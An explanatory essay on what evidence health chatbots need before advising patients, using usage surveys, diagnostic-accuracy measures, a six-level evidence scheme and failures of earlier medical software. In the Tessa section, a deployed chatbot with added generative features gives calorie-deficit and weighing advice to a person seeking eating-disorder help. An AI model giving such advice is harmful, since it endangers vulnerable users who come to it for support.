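# What evidence should be required before language models give medical advice to patients

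## Medical advice from language models and the levels of evidence for a diagnostic tool

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text. People now ask these chatbots about symptoms, test results and medicines. Researchers usually measure a model's medical knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule. An early example is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Models now routinely outscore people on licensing exams, as Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) note in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks.

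A model can answer nearly every question in such an exam correctly, but no patient takes part, so the score doesn't show whether people who follow the model's advice end up better off. Gong and colleagues describe the step from exam to clinical practice as "poorly characterized". McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, treat benchmarks like MedQA as an early signal that captures recall of facts more than usefulness. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in healthcare and found that only 5% had used data from real patient care, according to the summary in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*. Of these studies, 95.4% examined accuracy and 4.6% examined readiness for deployment.

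### How many people ask, and what the products offer

About a third of American adults take health questions to a chatbot. KFF (2026), a US health policy research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. In the same poll, 80% had gone to a health professional for information and 68% to a search engine. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, gives a figure of 34%, counting anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* gives a lower estimate of 25%, from a survey that Gallup and West Health ran at the end of 2025. Use has grown fast, with 29% of adults asking at least monthly in a second KFF (2026) poll from May 2026, up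 from 17% in June 2024.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) gives a daily figure of more than 40 million.

Speed was the most common motive among users in KFF's March poll, 65% of whom named quick information or support as a major reason. Next came wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%) and privacy (36%). Nearly one in five said they could not afford a provider, and about as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave that lack of access as a major reason. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health rose in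 the evening and at night. People may therefore use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, instead of searching the web, or when they would otherwise get no advice, and anyone who evaluates the chatbot has to know which.

Some users act on the answer without seeing a clinician. In the March poll, 58% of those who had asked about their physical health later followed up with a doctor, and about four in ten did not. Raynes and Maese found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of AI advice. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI advice.

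Several technology companies have released dedicated health products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health inside the chatbot in January 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that it would help with test results, appointments, diets and workouts but would not make formal diagnoses. In July, OpenAI opened a revised version to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan. Users can connect Apple Health and medical records from US hospital systems so that the chatbot can compare a new lab result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, explain a visit note, or go through the options a doctor has raised. OpenAI made the revision partly because, among people with access to the first version, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside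 the dedicated space. A validation study limited to that space would therefore have missed most of the advice.

OpenAI also reports that hundreds of physicians helped write realistic test scenarios and scoring rubrics, that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on the HealthBench Professional benchmark, and that physicians tried the product extensively before release. The company tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. Its announcement includes no figures on what users did after reading an answer or how their health changed.

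### Four kinds of advice

General information explains a condition, a test or a drug without assessing the person asking. For example, a user may ask what ferritin is, or what their doctor meant by atrial fibrillation. In KFF's March poll, 19% of adults said they had used AI to explain tests, lab results or diagnoses.

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. It results in a disposition, the recommended next step, which can range from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage means advising care that is less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising care that is more urgent. About one in six adults have asked AI for help deciding whether to seek care.

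A diagnosis names the likely cause of the symptoms, and a quarter of the adults in Pew Research Center's survey use chatbots for this. Triage decides how urgently the patient needs care. A tool can get either one right and the other wrong. Someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whether the cause is a heart attack or a torn aorta, so a chatbot that advises calling one may do no harm even if its diagnosis is mistaken. But a chatbot that correctly suspects appendicitis and suggests an appointment next week is dangerously wrong about the urgency.

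Treatment advice covers what to take, do or stop doing, such as a dose, an exercise, or whether two drugs can be taken together. In the March poll, 19% of adults had used AI to understand or compare treatment options. Such advice can lead directly to injury, because people can take many medicines without anyone's permission.

In practice one reply often mixes all four. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with self-care (sit down, sip water, eat something light), then gave a long list of signs that would justify calling 911 and named common causes from dehydration to anxiety. It put its questions about the symptoms at the end, where a dizzy person is least likely to reach them. Hua and colleagues coded the right response at that point as asking for the missing information, with a brief precaution, because dizziness with one-sided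 weakness would have required an ambulance, while dizziness from a skipped meal would have required very little.

The mix also shifts over the course of an illness. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients through four weeks of diaries and then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to weigh decisions, prepare for talks with clinicians and make sense of medical language afterwards. They also used them for company and emotional support, which none of the four kinds fully covers. The divisions still matter because each kind of advice can fail differently, and because regulators decide whether a product is a medical device largely by its maker's stated purpose.

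### The measures and the terms of a trial

Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to a chatbot and 50 of them need emergency care. The chatbot sends 45 of those 50 to hospital, so its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition that a test detects, is 45/50, or 90%. It correctly reassures 760 of the 950 who do not need emergency care, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition that the test clears, is 760/950, or 80%. It misses five emergencies and raises 190 false alarms. Fewer than one in five of the people it sends to hospital need emergency care.

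Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be very misleading when the condition is rare. The chatbot in the example scores 80.5%, but one that told all 1,000 people to stay at home would score 95%, with a sensitivity of zero. McKinney and colleagues warn of the same problem with clinical notes. If 5% of notes mention a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is right 95% of the time but finds none of those notes.

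All these numbers depend on a reference standard, the answer that researchers accept as correct. The standard may be a scan when the question is whether a bone is fractured, but when the question is whether someone should see a doctor today, it is usually the opinion of clinicians, who may disagree. In that case, a model's measured sensitivity is only as reliable as the clinicians' consensus.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the accuracy of the advice. Patient outcomes describe what happens to the patient, such as death, complications, symptoms, admission to hospital and quality of life. Process measures fall between the two, and include the quality of a note, the diagnosis a doctor reaches and the prescription that follows. Researchers like process measures because they change sooner and more visibly than outcomes do. However, an improvement in a process measure, such as a faster diagnosis,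 is useful only if it leads to better patient outcomes.

Whether an outcome is good depends on the comparator, which is what researchers measure the tool against, such as a doctor, a nurse on a telephone line, a web search or no advice. The same chatbot in the same town may do worse than a doctor and better than no advice.

Comparing the health of people who use chatbots with that of people who do not cannot reliably show a chatbot's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. In Pew Research Center's data, 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those over 64, and 48% of people with upper incomes do, compared with 28% of those with lower incomes. Younger and richer people tend to be healthier anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the tool or the comparator by chance. The groups then start out similar in age, income, illness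 and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a sufficiently large difference at the end can be attributed to being offered the tool.

### Six levels of evidence

Medicine faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when hospitals quickly adopted computed tomography based on the images it produced. Radiologists began to ask what those images did for patients. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) arranged the possible answers in six levels. Researchers have since applied the scheme to tests in general, and with some adjustment it also applies to health chatbots.

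| Level | Question about a scan | Question about a health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Are the images good enough to read? | Does the tool give complete, stable answers and read an uploaded result correctly? |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How well does a reader of the images detect disease and rule it out? | How often is the diagnosis or disposition right, against a reference standard? |
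| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the referring doctor revise the diagnosis? | Does the user gain a truer idea of what is wrong and how urgent it is? |
| 4. Treatment | Does the doctor change the plan? | Does the user act differently: go to hospital, book a visit, stay at home, stop a drug? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Is the patient healthier? | Are users healthier than similar people without the tool? |
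| 6. Benefit to society | Is the gain worth what it costs everyone? | Does the gain outweigh the costs, including needless visits and care that comes too late? |

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different runs, and rephrasing the question can change the answer again. For Level 1, McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend running every case repeatedly on a locked version of the model.

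At level 2, Fryback and Thornbury defined accuracy by the *interpretation* of the images, so their measure included a trained reader. Researchers who benchmark chatbots normally grade only the model's text, often against a rubric written by physicians, and do not test how a person at home would interpret it. A benchmark score is therefore weaker level 2 evidence than a radiologist's sensitivity, even when the percentages are the same.

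For level 3, imaging researchers have asked doctors in what share of cases a scan was helpful, or had them estimate the probability of a disease before and after seeing the scan. Surveys of chatbot users provide plenty of the first kind of evidence. In Pew Research Center's survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called it extremely or very helpful, and 48% called it somewhat helpful. KFF found that 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health. But a reassuring wrong answer can also feel helpful. The before-and-after method is better if the researchers also know which belief is correct.

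The skipped visits that Raynes and Maese counted are level 4 evidence because they show that the chatbots changed what people did. Whether the change was good depends on how many of those visits the patients needed, which researchers cannot determine from a survey. For level 5, they would have to follow the patients, which few researchers do even for conventional tests. In *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012) point out that researchers rarely run randomised trials of diagnostic tests and usually settle for studies of measures such as sensitivity and specificity.

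Level 6 includes effects on people who never used the chatbot. Hua and colleagues note that needless advice to seek urgent care adds to the demand on emergency departments, where crowding is associated with delays and worse outcomes. Level 6 also includes any benefits to users who could not have paid for a visit.

According to Fryback and Thornbury, success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at the levels above. "Not sufficient" is hard to dispute, but "logically necessary" needs some care, because a new test can help patients without being more accurate than the old one. It may be quicker, safer, or available where the old one was not. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) takes an example from a large collection of trials that randomised patients to different tests and followed them through treatment.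 In that trial, patients with pneumonia from mechanical ventilation got results from a rapid antibiotic test 2.8 days earlier than from the standard one, and had fewer days of fever and fewer days on the ventilator. A chatbot that is somewhat less accurate than a doctor but available at any hour might do good in the same way. It would still need some accuracy, though not necessarily more than the doctor has.

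### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

A correct answer improves someone's health only if several further things happen. The user has to understand it and then act on it, and the care that follows has to work. For a person who depends on the chatbot's answer, the probability of benefit is a product:

P(benefit) = P(answer correct) × P(understood, if correct) × P(acted on, if understood) × P(care helps, if acted on)

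With invented values of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, the result is about 0.28. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% increases it to 0.29, while raising the share of users who understand the answer from 70% to 80% increases it to 0.32. Once a model answers most questions correctly, further gains on a benchmark may do little for patients, and improving later steps in the chain may help them more.

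A trained reader used to make sure that a diagnostic tool's output was understood. In a US national assessment of adult literacy that Hua and colleagues cite, 12% of adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic or lower. The dizziness reply contained sound medical content, but the next step was hard to pick out. Users can also leave out the symptom that matters when they describe their case to the model. In a randomised study from Oxford, members of the public who consulted a language model did no better than those who used their ordinary sources, although the models did well when researchers gave them the full cases.

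Even trained doctors often do not act on a new test's result. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that can show whether lung cancer has spread, in patients awaiting surgery. PET correctly identified patients with incurable disease, whom an operation would not help. But the share of patients who avoided having their chest opened did not change, because the surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding with their standard operative staging. In another trial, researchers added a genetic test to the usual analysis of nasal swabs to tell viral from bacterial chest infections sooner. Treatment began no earlier, because the physicians would not rely on the new result alone and waited for the usual analysis.

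Patients may not act on a chatbot's answer because they doubt it, as the surgeons doubted the PET scan. Few chatbot users have strong trust in what they read. Cost may also stop them. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% told KFF that the cost of a provider was a major reason for turning to AI. "See a doctor this week" may be the right advice for them and still not lead to a visit.

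The last link is the treatment. Even an exact diagnosis won't do much to shorten a cough caused by a cold. Where good treatment exists, a better test can help patients a great deal. When urologists used fluorescent light to look for early bladder cancer, they found and treated more lesions at the first examination, and the cancer came back less often. A test result can also do harm by itself. Patients with low back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain and poorer health than patients who had only a consultation, possibly because harmless irregularities on the film gave them a reason to feel ill. A chatbot that explains every borderline value in a blood panel could plausibly have the same effect, though the X-ray trial did not test this.

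Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues conclude that accuracy should not serve as a surrogate for patient health, and they advise trialists to measure each step between the test and the patient's health. In the PET trial, records of further tests and decisions prevented a misreading of the result by showing that the scan had worked but the treatment strategy around it had not. If a chatbot trial recorded only admissions and deaths, researchers would have to guess whether the model had been wrong or the users had ignored it.

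### When accuracy is enough

A trial for every tool would be slow and expensive, and there is a respectable argument, based partly on sample size, that many tests do not need one. A new test can help only the patients whose care it changes. If it changes care for 5% of those tested, and those patients' risk of a bad outcome falls by ten percentage points, the average reduction across everyone tested is half a point. The number of participants a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference it must detect, so detecting a difference of half a point instead of ten takes about 400 times as many people.

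Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006), in *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient to Evaluate a Diagnostic Test*, explain when researchers can evaluate a new test without running a new trial. Existing treatment trials enrolled patients identified by an old test and showed that treating them helps. If a new test identifies the same patients, the same benefit applies, and researchers don't need to prove it again. Evidence of accuracy is therefore enough for a new test that is as sensitive as the old one and either safer or more specific, because it finds the same cases with less harm or fewer false alarms.

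A more sensitive test finds extra cases, which may be milder, earlier or of a different type from the ones in the treatment trials. Treatment might help those people less, or only expose them to side effects. Lord and colleagues would therefore wait for a randomised trial, unless there is good reason to think that the extra cases are the same sort of disease or respond to treatment in the same way.

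The argument makes an exception to a rule that its proponents accept. Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, hold that the decision to use a test should rest on evidence that it improves outcomes, or brings other benefits without harming patients, and that long-term trials of test and treatment together are ideal in principle. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, take a middle position on studies that measure changes in patients' care but not in their health, which is level 4 in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. Such studies can stand in for outcome studies only where the change in care validly predicts benefit.

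A chatbot could meet the conditions in a narrow role. For example, nurses on a hospital telephone line might ask scripted questions and assign each caller one of four dispositions. If a language model took over the questioning, its results could be compared with the nurses', the callers would be the same, and a nurse would still receive the result and arrange the care. If a study of accuracy on real calls showed that the model matched the nurses' sensitivity and raised fewer false alarms, that study would provide most of the evidence needed.

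A general-purpose chatbot open to everyone mostly fails to meet the conditions Lord, Irwig and Simes set for accepting a diagnostic test on accuracy data without a randomized trial. Many users would otherwise have consulted nobody, so there is no older test to compare the chatbot with. People who type in a symptom may be less ill than those who reach a clinic, and a tool that also looks through wearable data and old lab results will find abnormalities in people who feel well. Trials of treatment in clinic patients may not apply to either group. Lord, Irwig and Simes could also assume that a doctor would read the result and respond much as before, but patients read a chatbot's answer themselves, and how they will interpret it is uncertain.

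The evidence required also depends on the kind of advice. An explanation of what a drug is for has no target condition, so sensitivity and specificity do not apply. It should be tested instead for whether the facts are right and the reader understands them. A treatment recommendation can rely on the trials behind a guideline if the person asking resembles the patients in those trials and the model has enough information to establish that. Diagnosis for the general public is the weakest candidate for relying on existing trials, because it would be expected to find extra and milder cases.

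In emergency triage, effective treatment exists for strokes, heart attacks and sepsis, and a nurse on the telephone would also send in many of the people who need it. Much of the remaining doubt about using a language model is whether users describe the right symptoms, recognise the model's instruction to seek emergency care, and go to hospital. Researchers can test the first two by giving written cases to members of the public, without following anyone to hospital.

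## Medical software that passed its tests and failed in use

Hospitals and health services used software to flag disease and recommend care long before chatbots existed. They adopted several products on evidence from the lower levels of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, usually accuracy on stored records or test cases. Researchers and users later found that the products did little for patients or gave advice that could have harmed them. Four of the seven tools below look for a single condition and report to clinicians or nurses. Watson for Oncology advised cancer doctors, and Babylon and Tessa advised the public.

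### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic reported that the model's discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

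In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the Epic Sepsis Model against nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert on nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff who looked only at each patient's first alert would have had to assess eight people to find one case. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. For every 1,000 admissions, these figures imply that the model would flag about 180 patients, about 22 of them with sepsis, and miss more than 40 others who had it.

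Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined a case. It counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that such a model learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Jenna Wiens, who led later work on the model, suspects that some of its input data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A blood culture, for instance, is a strong sign of sepsis because doctors order one when they already suspect sepsis. Testing the model on another hospital's records, and counting only the scores from before treatment, would have exposed the problem without putting patients at risk.

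Epic disputed the study. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company cites 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. It also argues that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. The threshold affects the number of alerts but not the area under the curve, which covers every possible threshold. Results elsewhere varied, with areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in the external validations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

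Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

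Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to switch it on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores, which is known as shadow deployment. The same scores gave an area under the curve of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. Under the definition used to train the model, staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case.

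Neither study was designed to show whether fewer patients died. There is some randomised evidence for sepsis alerts in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a trial in 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trials are much too small to show whether alerts reduce deaths. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* pools trials of prediction models, with 927 participants in total, and estimates that a firm answer would require 8,262 participants.

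### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. The evidence for it came largely from laboratory studies on selected films. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. With it, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of cancer-free cases they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The films were deliberately hard, since an earlier reading had missed all 31 cancers. About one case in four was a cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening.

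Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for the software in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, and it eventually cost more than $400 million a year nationally. At seven facilities that introduced the software between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by almost 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

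*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether inexperienced users or old film technology could explain the software's poor results. It compared 495,818 readings of digital mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was nearly equal, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

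The number of false marks helps explain the result. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues cite, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. In a large study of digital mammograms, radiologists' readings were much the same with or without the marks. The software may also lead radiologists to miss more cancers. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without, perhaps because they paid less attention to unmarked areas. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result.

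A comparison in routine screening, where cancer is rare, would have revealed all this before Medicare paid for the software nationally. Joshua Fenton drew that lesson from the 2015 results in his commentary *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, arguing that society should hold back broad investment in a new technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. Newer deep-learning software has since been tested in such a study, Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists using standard double reading.

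### Alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function. It occurs in about 15% of hospital patients, often without symptoms, and doctors record fewer than half of the cases. A computer can detect it with a simple rule, such as a rise in blood creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. Many US health systems and the UK's National Health Service introduced automatic alerts because they assumed that doctors who noticed the injury would treat it better.

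*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested pop-up alerts for the condition in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of the patients, the alert appeared when a clinician opened the record. For the others, the system recorded the alert without showing it. The alerts were accurate. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have the condition, all because of laboratory errors.

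The alerts changed care a little. Doctors documented the injury in 70.0% of patients with an alert and 63.0% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8% respectively. But patients with an alert did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group. Wilson and colleagues treat this finding, from a secondary analysis of 765 patients, as a hypothesis. Chance is hard to accept as the explanation, because the P value was 0.003 and the death rate in the usual-care group matched those hospitals' rate from two years before the trial. The researchers looked for a mechanism in extra fluids, drug exposure and the number of other alerts, and found none. The interim safety checks had pooled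 all six hospitals, which made an excess of deaths in the two smallest harder to notice. An ethics board had waived patients' consent because the alerts seemed to carry little risk.

A study of the alerts' accuracy could not have predicted any of this. Showing it required a randomised trial that counted deaths, and health services had installed the alerts without one. Later trials tested alerts that gave doctors something more specific to do. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with recommended treatments in 2,208 patients and found that it changed treatment but not outcomes. Wilson's group then tested alerts that named potentially harmful drugs the patient was taking. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler) reported that doctors stopped those drugs more often and that outcomes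 improved in one subgroup. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covered 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Google developed a deep-learning system that detects this damage, diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. On stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, it found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders found 74%. The comparison excluded photographs too poor to grade.

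Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Before it arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review, and nurses varied in how well they could judge the images. The system was supposed to give an immediate answer, but it rejected about a fifth of the first 1,800 or so photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so pictures came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads while patients queued.

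Refusing a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the protocol sent patients with ungradable images to a specialist, who might be a long journey away, even when the nurse could see that the eye was probably healthy. Some of these patients lost a day's work because poor lighting had spoiled the photograph. A few weeks of observation in ordinary clinics revealed the problem, and Google deserves some credit for doing this and publishing the findings before a wider release. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a prospective study of more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, in which the system had a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 95% for sight-threatening disease.

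### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was an early attempt at general treatment advice. A cancer doctor entered a patient's details, and the software ranked the possible treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and hospitals in several countries bought it.

Most of the published evidence measured concordance, which is how often the software and a hospital's own doctors chose the same treatment. At Manipal Hospitals in India, the two agreed on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, after the doctors had reviewed the initial disagreements. Software that always agrees with doctors cannot improve their decisions, and the concordance rate does not show who was right when they disagree.

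Agreement was much lower at some other hospitals, and doctors outside the United States complained that the recommendations reflected American drugs and habits. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one invented case, a man with lung cancer was bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. IBM said it knew of no harm to a real patient. According to the documents, much of the training had relied on a small number of hypothetical cases.

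No randomised trial compared the survival of patients whose doctors used Watson with that of patients whose doctors did not. A cheaper study could have found many of the problems. Independent oncologists in each country could have judged Watson's plan and the doctor's plan for real local patients without knowing which was which. IBM stopped selling the product and in 2022 sold most of its health data business to an investment firm.

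### Babylon and the doctors' exam

The British company Babylon Health offered an app that asked people about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and what care to seek. In June 2018 it announced that its software had scored 81% on questions modelled on the exam for new general practitioners. The average pass mark for the exam over the previous five years had been 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, objected that Babylon had compiled the questions from public sources and that no app could do a doctor's job.

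Babylon also published a study with somewhat better evidence. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), Razzaki, Baker and colleagues gave doctors and the software the same vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. An independent judge rated the results without knowing which came from the software. The software diagnosed patients about as accurately as the doctors did, and its triage was on average safer and only slightly less appropriate. Ten of the thirteen authors worked for Babylon.

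Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticised the study in *The Lancet* later that year. Doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms into the software. The study used few cases and reported no tests of statistical significance, and one weak doctor could lower the doctors' average. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that Babylon's system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse.

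Evidence from actual use is thin because Babylon never published a trial that followed the app's users. David Watkins, an NHS consultant, posted his own tests online. In one pair of tests, the app warned of a possible heart attack for a man with chest pain, but gave depression or a panic attack as the likely explanation for a woman of the same age with the same symptoms. Isolated tests like these cannot establish an error rate, but a study in which members of the public typed in their own symptoms could have done so, and it would also have met the critics' main objection. Babylon collapsed for financial reasons in 2023, before anyone had established the app's error rate in actual use.

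### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa had better evidence than most of the other tools here, because researchers had tested it in a randomised trial. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list. At three and six months, women given the chatbot worried somewhat less about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list. The trial version was rule-based, meaning people had written every message in advance and the software chose among them.

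The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative features that let the chatbot compose new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help and received advice on losing weight, including a daily calorie deficit and regular weighing. Such advice is common on diet websites but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within a day or so of Maxwell posting about it, and said it had not known about the generative features.

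The trial was sound, but it tested a different product from the one released. Asking the new version questions about dieting for a few hours before release would probably have revealed the fault. The trial also compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it could not show that the chatbot was an adequate substitute for the staffed telephone helpline that the association was closing at the time.

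### Causes of failure

Most of the tools failed for more than one reason. The table lists the main cause of each failure and the cheapest test likely to have exposed it.

| Tool | Evidence before wide use | Main cause of failure | Test that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Accuracy on past records | Wrong endpoint: it predicted when clinicians would recognise sepsis | Another hospital's records, with only the scores from before treatment |
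| Computer-aided mammography | Readings of selected films | Ignored alerts: thousands of false marks for each extra cancer | Comparison in routine screening |
| Kidney-injury alerts | A reliable detection rule | Wrong endpoint: more recognition did not improve health | Randomised trial that counts deaths |
| Google's retinopathy system | Accuracy on gradable stored photographs | Poor fit with the clinic: lighting, internet and referral rules | Observation in ordinary clinics |
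| Watson for Oncology | Agreement with doctors | Wrong endpoint: agreement does not show who is right | Blinded review of plans for local patients |
| Babylon | Exam questions and vignettes | Different patients: doctors had typed in the test cases | Study with members of the public |
| Tessa | Randomised trial of a rule-based version | Changed product | New test after the generative features |

These seven examples are known because the software failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often medical software fails. They are more useful for showing where a chatbot might go wrong, though some apply to chatbots better than others.

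Epic's first model ranked patients poorly, and a better model fixed much of that. Language models already do well on written cases, so the kidney alerts may be the closer parallel. Those alerts gave correct information to the right person, but patients were no healthier. Epic's labeling problem could also recur. If researchers grade a chatbot's triage against what doctors did rather than what patients turned out to need, a high score may only show that the model imitates doctors, including their mistakes.

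However, the older tools were used by trained doctors. Radiologists could dismiss a wrong mark, and oncologists could overrule Watson. A patient at home often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so there are fewer checks to stop bad advice from causing injury. Software such as AI Consult, which uses a language model to advise clinicians in Kenya, is closer to the older tools in this respect than ChatGPT is.

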